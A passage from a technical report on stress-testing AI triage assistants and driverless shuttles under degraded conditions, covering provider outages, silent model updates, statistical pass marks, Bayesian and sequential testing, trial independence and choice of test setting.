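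Frequencies should come from records where possible. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a test program that bases its mix of faults on incidents found in 1,774 repositories of software that connects AI models to outside tools, and separates permanent, transient and intermittent faults. A test list should also separate them, since staff may cope better with a service that stays down than with one that keeps coming back for a minute at a time. Accounts of individual AI failures are less helpful for ranking because, as Pan and colleagues point out, they lack a denominator.

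### Which combinations to test

A list of 12 conditions contains 66 pairs and 220 triples. At 50 trials each, the single conditions would take 600 trials, the pairs 3,300 and the triples 11,000. Few teams could run all these trials, most of which would be a waste of time.

Short, unrelated conditions rarely coincide. If two conditions arise independently f₁ and f₂ times a year, and last d₁ and d₂ years each time, the expected number of overlaps per year is about

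f₁ × f₂ × (d₁ + d₂)

With twenty one-hour outages and ten three-hour surges in calls a year, an overlap would occur about once in eleven years.

This calculation fails when the conditions have a common cause. A severe storm can cut the power, overload the mobile network, triple the number of emergency calls and stop staff from getting to work. The chance of all four together is then close to the chance of a severe storm, which is much higher than the product of their separate probabilities. The team should test common causes first because they produce the most likely combinations, and one storm scenario covers six pairs and four triples of these conditions. To find common causes, the team can list everything that two or more parts rely on, such as a power supply, a data centre, a model or a shift of staff, and write down what would stop working without it.

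A backup AI provider may fail from the same cause as the main one. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, ChatGPT was available 99.64 percent of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic's claude.ai 99.4 percent. If their failures were independent, both would be unavailable together for about three minutes in those 90 days. But on 3 September 2026 alone, OpenAI and Anthropic logged incidents that overlapped for 78 minutes, and xAI's Grok had trouble the same day. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a cause, the incidents were not necessarily complete outages, and one bad day could be a coincidence. Still, Notebookcheck notes that outsiders can hardly tell which services share infrastructure, so an ambulance service should not assume that two subscriptions fail independently. It also should not assume that a second AI program will catch the first one's mistakes. Pan and colleagues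 cite experiments in which AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks over several steps) tended to fail together when they were built on the same model.

After common causes, three kinds of pair deserve a test:

- One condition removes the safeguard against the other. Staff are the safeguard against a provider outage, so the team should test an outage with staff who are out of practice.
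- One condition can go unnoticed for a long time. If a silent change of model happens 0.86 times a year and lasts a month before anyone notices, it will overlap with one of ten annual surges about once every 17 months, even though outages are far more frequent.
- Each condition uses up the same spare capacity. Ten call takers who spend five minutes on each call can handle 120 calls an hour. If slow responses add a minute, they can handle 100. They could cope with 110 calls an hour, or with slow responses on a normal day of 90 calls, but not with both.

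For the remaining pairs, Pan and colleagues recommend experimental designs that vary several factors at once. A run with four conditions covers six pairs, which saves time, but if it fails, testers need further runs to find which pair caused the failure. Testers can also disrupt the connections most likely to spoil the final result, an approach that *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) mentions among earlier methods.

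### A list for emergency-call triage

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how organisations run services of this kind. The study draws on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed AI agents and on 306 survey responses, all collected between April and November 2025. Eighty-six of the responses described systems in production or pilot use. Sixty-eight percent of these systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied on people to check the output.

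Respondents could skip questions, so both figures come from small groups: 60 people answered the first question and 31 the second. The survey also drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The results are therefore better evidence of how experienced teams work than of how common each practice is. They suggest that human backup is normal. But 72 percent of respondents said they use agents partly to reduce hours of human work, so the people who provide the backup may be getting less practice.

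Emergency triage also needs faster answers than most current uses of agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 66 percent of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. A good record in those services is weak evidence about emergency calls, so the ambulance service has to consider at least six conditions itself.

**Provider outage.** Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 used closed models, which customers usually cannot run on their own computers. Notebookcheck reports 90-day availability of 99.94 percent for OpenAI's developer interface and 99.5 percent for Anthropic's, which means 1.3 and 10.8 hours of downtime a quarter. An ambulance service that takes 60 calls an hour would receive 78 to 648 calls in that time. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues,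 2025) reports 104 outages of the OpenAI interface in the 43 months up to August 2024, with an average length of 76 minutes. One ChatGPT outage in April 2024 lasted three hours, and engineers spent all but about 17 minutes of it finding the cause. A drill should therefore last at least three hours.

The older figures may understate the problem. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that days of major disruption across four AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. But those counts come from user complaints, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

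**Slow responses** may be worse than an outage, because a call taker may keep waiting for an answer that seems about to arrive. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's AI services between April and June 2025. About 60 percent began in the software that runs the models, and about 40 percent of those were timeouts, or roughly a quarter of all the incidents. Another study of Microsoft's services, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), found that infrastructure was the main cause, so the proportions evidently depend on the services, the period and how engineers classify incidents. In either case, timeouts are common enough to test.

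**Silent change of model version.** A provider can alter a model without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 connections to models from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words or word fragments. They treated a sudden, lasting shift in those probabilities as a suspected change and found 37, or 0.86 per connection per year. At that rate, a six-month pilot using one connection would have a 35 percent chance of including at least one. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in models whose weights are public, and none were in OpenAI's 19 connections. No provider confirmed any of them, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

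A changed model still answers promptly, so a monitor that counts errors will not raise an alarm. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) says such a change takes between a day and several weeks to notice, and describes a change to GPT-4 in March 2023 that came to light after about a week through developers' forum posts. The effect can be large. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

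*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an AI agent as soon as its provider releases a new version, and reinstating it only after it has passed its tests again. This is sensible for an audit tool, but in an emergency control room a suspension amounts to an outage. The rule also works only if somebody knows about the change. The ambulance service could run Chauvin and colleagues' check for such changes, which would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23 percent of the connections they tried on one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. Where those are unavailable, the service could send the assistant a fixed set of recorded calls every day and compare the answers. It would have to repeat each call several times, because a model can answer the same question differently without having changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study,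 a piece of AI-written code passed every test one day and failed one the next, and either a silent change or ordinary variation could have been the cause.

**Missing patient data.** An empty record is easier to handle than a wrong one because the call taker can see that it is empty. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar difference in fault-injection trials of five AI agents. On average, the agents passed 8.6 to 10 trials out of 10 when a tool failed outright, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data. The tests should therefore include an empty record, an outdated record and another patient's record.

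A **surge in calls** affects the staff and the assistant together. Each additional call adds requests to the provider, which may reject those above a limit, as happened in about 3 percent of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues examined. Chu and colleagues found strong weekly and monthly patterns in the failures of OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. The ambulance service should check whether its provider fails more often during the ambulance service's busy hours.

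**Staff out of practice.** Notebookcheck's figures imply that a call taker who works 36 hours a week would be on duty for 17 minutes to 2.3 hours of downtime each quarter. The more reliable the provider, the less practice staff get at working without the assistant, and new recruits may never have learned how. The service cannot test this condition before launch with its current staff, who still remember the old way of working. At the start, it should measure how quickly and accurately they triage calls without the assistant, then repeat the measurement before each later stage.

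Putting the conditions in order gives a short list of tests, all with recorded or acted calls rather than real patients.

| Order | Test | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No assistant for three hours, with triple the normal calls | A storm or major accident could cause both, and staff are the only backup |
| 2 | A different model version, without telling the staff | It can last for weeks, and error monitors do not detect it |
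| 3 | Empty, outdated and mistaken patient records | Agents handle bad data poorly, and a wrong record looks normal |
| 4 | Suggestions 20 seconds late, at the busiest normal hour | Timeouts are common, and the delay uses up spare capacity |
| 5 | The first test again, with staff who have used the assistant for six months | Practice fades, so this test belongs before the second stage |

### Conditions that nobody listed

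The next disaster may come from a condition that is not on the list, because all three methods depend on what the team knows and can imagine. A long, tidy list can also make people feel safer than they are.

Some tests should therefore target the response to a lost function, whatever the cause. An outage, a cyberattack, a severed cable and an unpaid bill can all leave the call taker with a blank screen, and one test covers them all, as with London's backup server. Center for Auto Safety takes this approach when it asks about the loss of sensors or computing from any cause, including a security breach. The triage service could remove the suggestions, the transcript, the patient records and the telephone system one at a time, and then several together. The combined tests are needed because an unforeseen cause may also remove the backup. For example, a cyberattack that blocks the assistant could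 also lock the file with the triage instructions.

These tests work only if somebody notices the loss. When the assistant gives a confident but wrong answer, the screen looks normal. The service can plant wrong suggestions in practice calls and count how many the call takers reject. This lets it find out whether staff would notice if the model underrated a stroke, even without knowing what might cause that error.

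## Setting the pass mark and the number of tests

Each test on the list needs a pass mark. The one given earlier for the shuttle, a conditional failure probability below one in 100 at 95 percent confidence, was only an illustration. To choose a real one, the people who design the gate decide how much harm they would accept and work backwards from that.

### From a risk budget to a pass mark

A risk budget is the highest rate of harm that the gate's authors will accept. For one degraded condition,

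harm rate = frequency of the condition × conditional failure probability

Suppose the budget for network losses is one harmful failure in 10 million hours of operation, and a shuttle loses its network once in 10,000 hours. Then

allowed conditional failure probability = (1/10,000,000) ÷ (1/10,000) = 1/1,000

The illustrative mark of one in 100 would therefore exceed this budget tenfold.

A rate per hour is hard to judge, so it helps to convert the budget into harm across the whole fleet. If 500 shuttles each run 4,000 hours a year, this budget allows one harmful failure every five years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same conversion for airliners. With a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Because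 each aircraft has many critical systems, Littlewood and Strigini do not find this limit unreasonable, even though it sounds extreme.

The harm rates of different conditions add up, so a budget for the whole system has to cover all of them. If network losses get half of the one-in-10-million budget, their pass mark tightens to one in 2,000. It makes sense to give larger shares to the conditions that are hardest to test.

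The frequency of the degraded condition matters as much as the budget, and developers often have only a rough estimate of it. If a system loses its network three times in 30,000 hours, the estimated frequency is one loss in 10,000 hours, but with so few events the 95 percent upper limit is about one in 3,900 hours. Using the upper limit is more cautious, and it lowers the allowed failure probability from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,600.

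A condition that affects the whole fleet at once needs its own limit on the probability of failure. If a city-wide blackout happens once every three years, and the city will accept blocked ambulance routes from that cause once every 300 years, then the probability that a blackout leads to blocked routes can be at most one in 100. Each trial is one blackout involving every shuttle, so 500 shuttles in a single blackout count as one trial.

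### The zero-failure test

The simplest test runs the condition n times and passes the system only if it never fails. Let R be the required reliability in the condition, so that a pass mark of one in 1,000 means R = 0.999. If the trials are independent, a system exactly at the limit gets through all of them with probability

R × R × … × R = Rⁿ

The gate's authors want that probability to be small. At confidence C, it must be no more than 1 − C, so

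Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(R) is negative, gives the smallest sufficient number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

Demonstrating a reliability (R) of 0.99 with 95 percent confidence takes 299 trials with no failures, and demonstrating 0.999 takes 2,995. At 95 percent confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the allowed failure probability. The same bound limits what tests can show about an AI model's dangerous abilities when the tests find none.

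"95 percent confidence" means that a system at the limit, or worse, had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that a system that passed is good enough.

| Confidence | Clean trials for one in 100 | Clean trials for one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 693 |
| 90% | 230 | 2,302 |
| 95% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 99% | 459 | 4,603 |

Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply this formula to road miles in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. They note that 95 and 99 percent are common confidence levels, but that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent for components. At 50 percent, the developer of the shuttle could skip more than three-quarters of the trials, but half of all systems exactly at the limit would pass, which is too lenient for a failure that could kill someone.

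With the budget fixed at one in 10 million hours, the amount of testing needed depends on how often the condition occurs. The last column is based on one track running day and night, at ten minutes per trial.

| The condition arises once in | Allowed failure probability | Clean trials at 95% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7 months |
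| 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |

Rare conditions need fewer trials, which is convenient, though their frequencies are also the hardest to estimate.

A gate can also allow a few failures. If it allows k, the probability that a system at the limit passes is the chance of k or fewer failures in n trials, and the confidence is

C = 1 − Σ [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × Rⁿ⁻ⁱ × (1 − R)ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

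If one failure is allowed, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful failures is below one in 100 takes 473 trials, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 4,740. The extra trials make up for allowing a failure. A "harmful failure" on a closed track is one that would have hurt somebody on a road, and some people will object to passing a system after seeing one, but requiring zero failures also has a drawback.

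### False passes and false failures

A test can pass a bad system or fail a good one. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call the first error the consumer's risk and the second the producer's risk. The formula controls only the consumer's risk. The producer's risk depends on how much better than the limit the system really is.

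Suppose a shuttle fails in one of every 10,000 network losses, a tenth of a limit of one in 1,000. Its chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure is 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵, or 74 percent, so it fails the test 26 percent of the time.

| Failures allowed | Trials | System at the limit passes | System twice as good fails | System ten times as good fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 78% | 26% |
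| 1 | about 4,740 | 5% | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 5% | 61% | 3% |

A developer whose system is only twice as good as the gate requires will probably fail under any of these plans, so it should aim for about ten times as good. If trials are cheap, the developer should also ask for a plan that allows one or two failures, because such a plan gives the public the same protection and rejects fewer good systems. The number of allowed failures must be set before the first trial.

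The zero-failure test is much better at stopping poor systems. A system with twice the maximum allowed failure rate passes only about once in 400 attempts.

### Retesting after a failure

Those figures are for a single attempt. If a developer whose system is exactly at the limit can start again after each failure, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent

The system has not improved. Retrying also takes relatively little testing, since an attempt stops at the first failure and a system at the limit averages only about 950 trials per attempt. Readers could not tell a report that describes only the tenth attempt from a report of a first-time pass.

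The gate should therefore count every attempt, including those that the developer abandoned, and make each one harder to pass than the last. One way is to allow a 2.5 percent chance of a false pass on the first attempt and halve it for each further attempt, so that the total chance of a false pass never exceeds 5 percent. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, the first attempt then takes 3,688 trials without a failure, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073. Each retry adds about 693 trials, which is a fair burden and still lets any developer try again.

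A fix made before the second attempt often removes the fault, as most developers will say, but it can also introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to how much damage a bad fix can do to reliability. They know of no way to become confident in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. They also report that engineers on some large systems eventually reached a point where another fix was as likely to make the software worse as better. The 2,000 trials that a shuttle passed before a fix are therefore evidence about the earlier version of its software.

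Even when every fix works, further testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

It is harder to settle whether every change should reset the count to zero. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting only the parts that a change affects, which is sensible if the developer can identify them. That can be hard. In 1992, one programmer's leftover code brought down London's whole dispatch server. Littlewood and Strigini recommend running separate functions on separate hardware so that errors cannot spread in unexpected ways. A partial retest seems reasonable for a new passenger display that has its own computer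 and no connection to the driving software, but the count should return to zero after a change to a program that shares memory with the braking software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* also describes methods for carrying some earlier evidence across a change, but they depend on grounds for believing that the new version is an improvement, which developers tend to believe anyway.

### The limits of testing

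For the rarest kinds of harm, the number of trials needed is too large to be practical. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause no more deaths than human drivers, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if no one died during the test, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years, and a lower death rate would take even longer to estimate.

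Fleets have grown since then. Two thousand robotaxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover 275 million miles in under three years. But a fleet of that size is already deployed, so its miles cannot be evidence for a gate before deployment. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough for injuries, which are about 70 times as frequent as deaths.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, found that the problem is even worse for software whose failure would bring down an aircraft. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

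They also considered whether engineers could predict the final version's reliability from the improvement after each fix. In one experiment, a program went from failing on 98 percent of inputs to failing on 0.08 percent as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

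A clean record is also weaker evidence of future performance than most people expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore only 50 percent. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must already have expected nearly a million before it.

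A gate on degraded conditions avoids part of this problem because testers create the condition instead of waiting for it. The shuttles would have to run for about 30 million hours in ordinary service to meet 2,995 network losses, which is as long as it would take to show a rate of one harmful failure in 10 million hours directly. Testers can create the same number of losses on a track in 500 hours. Butler and Finelli allow for this case. A system that has to act only once a month could show their one-in-a-billion reliability in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to test, and that somebody has to check whether each answer was right.

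The shortcut works for one condition at a time, and only if the frequency in the risk budget is correct. But it makes a pass mark of one in 1,000 practical, which is far from the failure rates that Butler and Finelli called infeasible to measure. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he added, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the most demanding safety requirements, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

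### Evidence from before the test

A developer usually has some evidence about a system's reliability before the trials begin, such as experience with similar systems, analysis of the design or tests of the parts. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the trial results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after the trials. However, the answer can depend heavily on the prior, and nobody has enough evidence to justify a probability for every possible rate.

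Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. As Salako and Zhao explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80 percent confidence that the system meets an engineering goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

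The calculation is short when the trials are independent and none fails. Let b be the limit in the pass mark, ε the stricter engineering goal, and θ the assessor's confidence before the test that the system meets the goal. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and a system that does not is only just over the limit, where it is hardest to catch. After n clean trials, the confidence that the system is within the limit is at least

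θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the shuttle, let b be one in 1,000 and ε one in 10,000.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The ordinary test needs 2,995. So the method saves trials only for an assessor who was already fairly confident, and at 50 percent it costs more. (The two kinds of confidence are not quite the same, since the Bayesian figure really is a probability that the system is good enough.)

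One way to justify the 90 percent prior is Littlewood and Strigini's formula for trust in a development method: after n successes in n projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent would take eight successful projects in a row, all similar to the new one and all with enough operating experience to show that they had met the goal. Few developers of driverless shuttles have such a record. In a workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observed that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong", and did not attribute this to dishonesty. If a gate accepts a prior, someone other than the developer should set it, and whoever runs the gate should publish the number of trials that the ordinary formula would have required.

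An assessor may care more about whether the next stage will pass without a failure than about the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst-case probability of a failure-free stage, which depends on the same kind of partial prior.

All of these methods also need good records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* found that coarse failure logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In its example, a safety monitor either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two unnecessary interventions and misses two real dangers, but a coarse log would show only four failures. Testers should therefore record the shuttle's unnecessary stops separately from the times it drove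 on when it should have stopped, and the gate may need a pass mark for each.

### Stopping a test early

A plan with a fixed number of trials wastes some of them when the result is clear early. Sequential testing lets the tester check the results after every trial and stop as soon as they are good enough to pass the system or bad enough to fail it. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s.

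The tester picks two failure rates, for instance one in 10,000 for a system that should pass and one in 1,000 for a system that should fail. After each trial, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at the higher rate than at the lower one. A failure multiplies this ratio by ten, and a success reduces it by about 0.09 percent. If the tester allows a 5 percent chance of failing a good system and a 5 percent chance of passing a bad one, the system passes when the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails when it rises to 19.

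The shuttle passes after 3,270 trials without a failure, and each failure adds about 2,560 successful trials to that requirement. It fails the test if a second failure comes within roughly the first 1,840 trials. On average, a system at the good rate would need about 4,100 trials and one at the bad rate about 2,500. A fixed plan with similar protection against both errors needs about 6,290. The saving is moderate, and it can't make a test of 300,000 trials practical.

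The stopping rules have to be set before the test starts. Suppose a tester plans 299 clean trials for a failure rate limit of one in 100, sees one failure, and continues to 473 trials because a plan of that length allows one failure. Either plan alone has a 5 percent chance of passing a system at the limit. Switching between them raises that chance to 7.6 percent, and further extensions raise it more. The calculation also assumes that the software doesn't change during the test, which makes sequential tests a poor fit for a team that releases a new version every week.

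### Whether the trials are independent

All the formulas so far assume that the trials are independent, and that assumption deserves more scrutiny than the choice between 95 and 99 percent.

Suppose a shuttle handles a network loss perfectly on most streets but always fails on one street in fifty, where tall buildings also block its satellite positioning. Its true conditional failure probability is 2 percent, twenty times the limit. If testers pick ten streets at random and run 300 trials on each, they have an 82 percent chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 trials, because repeating the test on the same street adds no information about other streets. To be 95 percent confident of including at least one bad street, they would need 149 different streets, though one trial on each would be enough.

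In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use the example of a nuclear protection system to illustrate how assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Software can be very likely to get through a long test without failing even though its failure probability is unacceptably high. Their *Demonstrating Software Reliability* lists reasons why failures cluster. Similar inputs tend to arrive together, as when an aircraft enters a patch of turbulence, and a first failure may corrupt the program's memory and cause others.

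An extension of conservative Bayesian inference accounts for an assessor's doubts about whether the tests are independent. Under this extension, an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system should not test it, because a long run of successes will eventually lower that confidence. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a record with none, because scattered failures suggest that the tests covered different situations, while a perfect run could mean that the testers kept repeating an easy one.

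Real records do show clustering. Pan and colleagues compared the monthly disengagements of four companies' cars in California with a model in which events occur independently at a steadily changing rate per mile. Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as the model predicted and Pony AI's three times as much, while Cruise's and Zoox's varied about as much as predicted. Waymo's disengagements per mile had seemed to fall by about 2 percent a month, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish that trend from no change.

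Testers can't use the pattern of failures to check for clustering in a zero-failure test, but they could measure how many seconds the shuttle takes to stop in each trial. If the times are similar on the same street or day but differ between streets or days, the trials are not independent, and the number of streets or days is a safer sample size than the number of trials.

Independence is just as important when a developer relies on a backup. Two devices that each fail one time in 32 would fail together about once in 1,000 if their failures were unrelated, and each would need only 95 clean trials instead of 2,995. But if the backup also fails in one in ten of the cases where the main device fails, both fail together one time in 320. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions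 failed together far more often than independent programs would. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. The developer should therefore test the main device and the backup together, with the full number of trials.

### Drawing trials from real conditions

The network losses in the trials also have to resemble those the shuttle will meet in service. Suppose 80 percent of real losses last a few seconds and 20 percent last longer, and the shuttle fails in one of every 200 long losses but never in a short one. Overall it fails once in 1,000 losses, which is exactly the limit. If the testers create only short losses because they are quicker to run, the shuttle will never fail. If half the losses they create are long, it will fail once in 400 and probably be rejected, although it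 is no less reliable in service.

The fairest approach is to recreate a random sample of real losses from the records, matching the length, speed, street and passenger load of each. Testers can report extra trials of the hard cases separately or weight them by how often those cases occur. How closely a track or a simulator can reproduce the real event is a separate problem.

Software that passes a test in the hardest version of a condition may still fail in a milder one, so testing only the hardest version is not enough. That approach often works for a bridge, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that software tends to fail because of particular combinations of events, not because of too much stress. A shuttle may stop safely when the network disappears entirely but respond badly when the network drops every other message. For the same reason, they warn, engineers cannot calculate a system's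 reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

### When the pass mark is out of reach

Sometimes the calculation calls for more trials than any developer could run. Whoever sets the gate should not then quietly loosen the pass mark to fit the schedule. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the system so that it depends less on the software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety equipment.

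The shuttle's developer can do something similar by making the condition rarer. If a shuttle loses its network once in 100 hours, a budget of one harmful failure in 10 million hours requires 299,572 clean trials and almost six years on the track. If a second mobile network reduces complete losses to one in 10,000 hours, the test takes 2,995 trials and three weeks. The developer then has to show that complete losses are that rare and that the two networks do not share masts or a power supply. About 30,000 hours without a complete loss would be enough, which 20 shuttles with attendants on board could collect in four and a half months.

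## Running the tests and judging the results

A developer that has agreed to 2,995 clean trials still has to decide where to run them and what counts as clean. The same network loss can produce different results in a simulator and on a street, and whether a stop is a pass or a failure depends on the testers' criteria.

### Where to run the tests

Developers can test a degraded condition in five main ways, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most realistic.

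| Method | Conditions it can reproduce | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Almost any, including collisions and city-wide failures | Anything that nobody put in the model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Late or lost data, memory errors, an overloaded computer | Real sensors in real weather |
| Closed site | Failed sensors, a lost network, dark signals, wet roads | The public, and the load from a large fleet |
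| Running in parallel without control | Whatever arises in the live service | What would have followed from the system's decisions |
| Live drill | Loss of the system with real staff and real demand | The most dangerous conditions, or how often the system fails |

Simulation lets testers cut a shuttle's network connection thousands of times in a night, and simulated collisions hurt no one. It is also the only practical way to cut off 500 shuttles repeatedly. But a simulated blackout won't produce a queue for remote staff unless the simulator includes the staff. The simulator also has to respond to what the shuttle does, so that braking late, for example, brings the shuttle closer to a pedestrian. Hobbs and colleagues object to testing autonomous systems on pre-recorded data because a recording does not change with the system's decisions.

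A hardware-in-the-loop rig uses the real control computer. A simulator sends it sensor data, and the computer sends back steering and braking commands. This can reveal timing problems that a pure simulation misses. Hobbs and colleagues had run thousands of simple simulations of an AI controller that points a satellite. When they moved it to the satellite's own processor, they found that the controller sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres and calculated some of them wrongly. They made ten runs on the processor and eight more with the satellite's control electronics attached. That many runs can expose a design error but is too few to judge whether a system meets a pass mark.

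On a closed site, testers can use the whole vehicle, with dummies in place of pedestrians. They can unplug a camera, switch off the traffic signals or flood the road. These trials take longer and cost more, and testers running three shuttles can't learn how the remote staff would cope with three hundred.

In parallel running, often called shadow mode, the new system receives live inputs and records what it would do, while people or an older system stay in control. An ambulance service could run its AI triage assistant on real calls without showing the suggestions to call takers, then compare the two sets of decisions. This exposes the assistant to real accents, bad phone lines and surges in demand. However, rare conditions take as long to arise as they would in a pilot. The comparison also loses its value after the first serious disagreement in a call, because nobody knows how the caller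 would have answered the assistant's next question. Because the new system has no control, testers can damage it safely. For example, they can cut off its patient records during a real emergency call without affecting the help the caller gets.

A live drill takes the system away from people who rely on it, at a time when the operator can protect them. The ambulance service might switch off the assistant for three hours on a quiet morning, with extra call takers in the building. Drills are good for finding practical problems, such as a locked cupboard of paper forms when nobody on the shift has the key. But a service that holds four drills a year would need about 75 years to complete 299, and no responsible operator would switch off the assistant during a major accident as a test. The operator can approximate those conditions with recorded or acted calls.

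### Whether a cheap test predicts a realistic one

Most developers would like to run nearly all their trials in the cheapest setting, which is reasonable only if the results there predict what happens on the road.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested 72 ways of disturbing data from cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers), such as fog, glare and random noise. They applied these first to recorded data, then to data replayed on a Volkswagen Passat's computers, and finally to live sensor data as the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street. Results on recorded data were a poor predictor of results on the street.

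| Disturbance | Effect on recorded data | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image reduced to fine detail | Small average steering error (0.10) | Collision at the highest severity, 96% of the way along |
| Raindrops in the camera image | Larger average steering error (0.80) | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Sudden random errors in lidar points | 96% of objects still detected | Failed at all three severities |
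| Lidar points removed at random | 74% of objects still detected | Completed the route at the highest severity |

Small steering errors can add up on a street because each one moves the car and changes the next image, whereas errors on a recording have no consequences. Averages also hid brief gaps in lidar detection. In runs that the car completed, it detected at least 94 percent of vehicles within five metres, but Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish from its detections for a moment and reappear. They think even such brief gaps could cause a collision.

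The study used one street and two fairly simple driving systems, and it included only 119 runs on the moving car. That is about one run for each combination of disturbance and severity, so any single row in the table could be due to chance. The mismatch across dozens of disturbances is less likely to be. Developers should therefore use cheap tests to find faults and reject weak versions, and run the trials that count towards the pass mark in the most realistic setting practical. If they want to count simulated trials, they should first repeat a sample of them on a track and check that the same trials fail.

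### Injecting a fault, step by step

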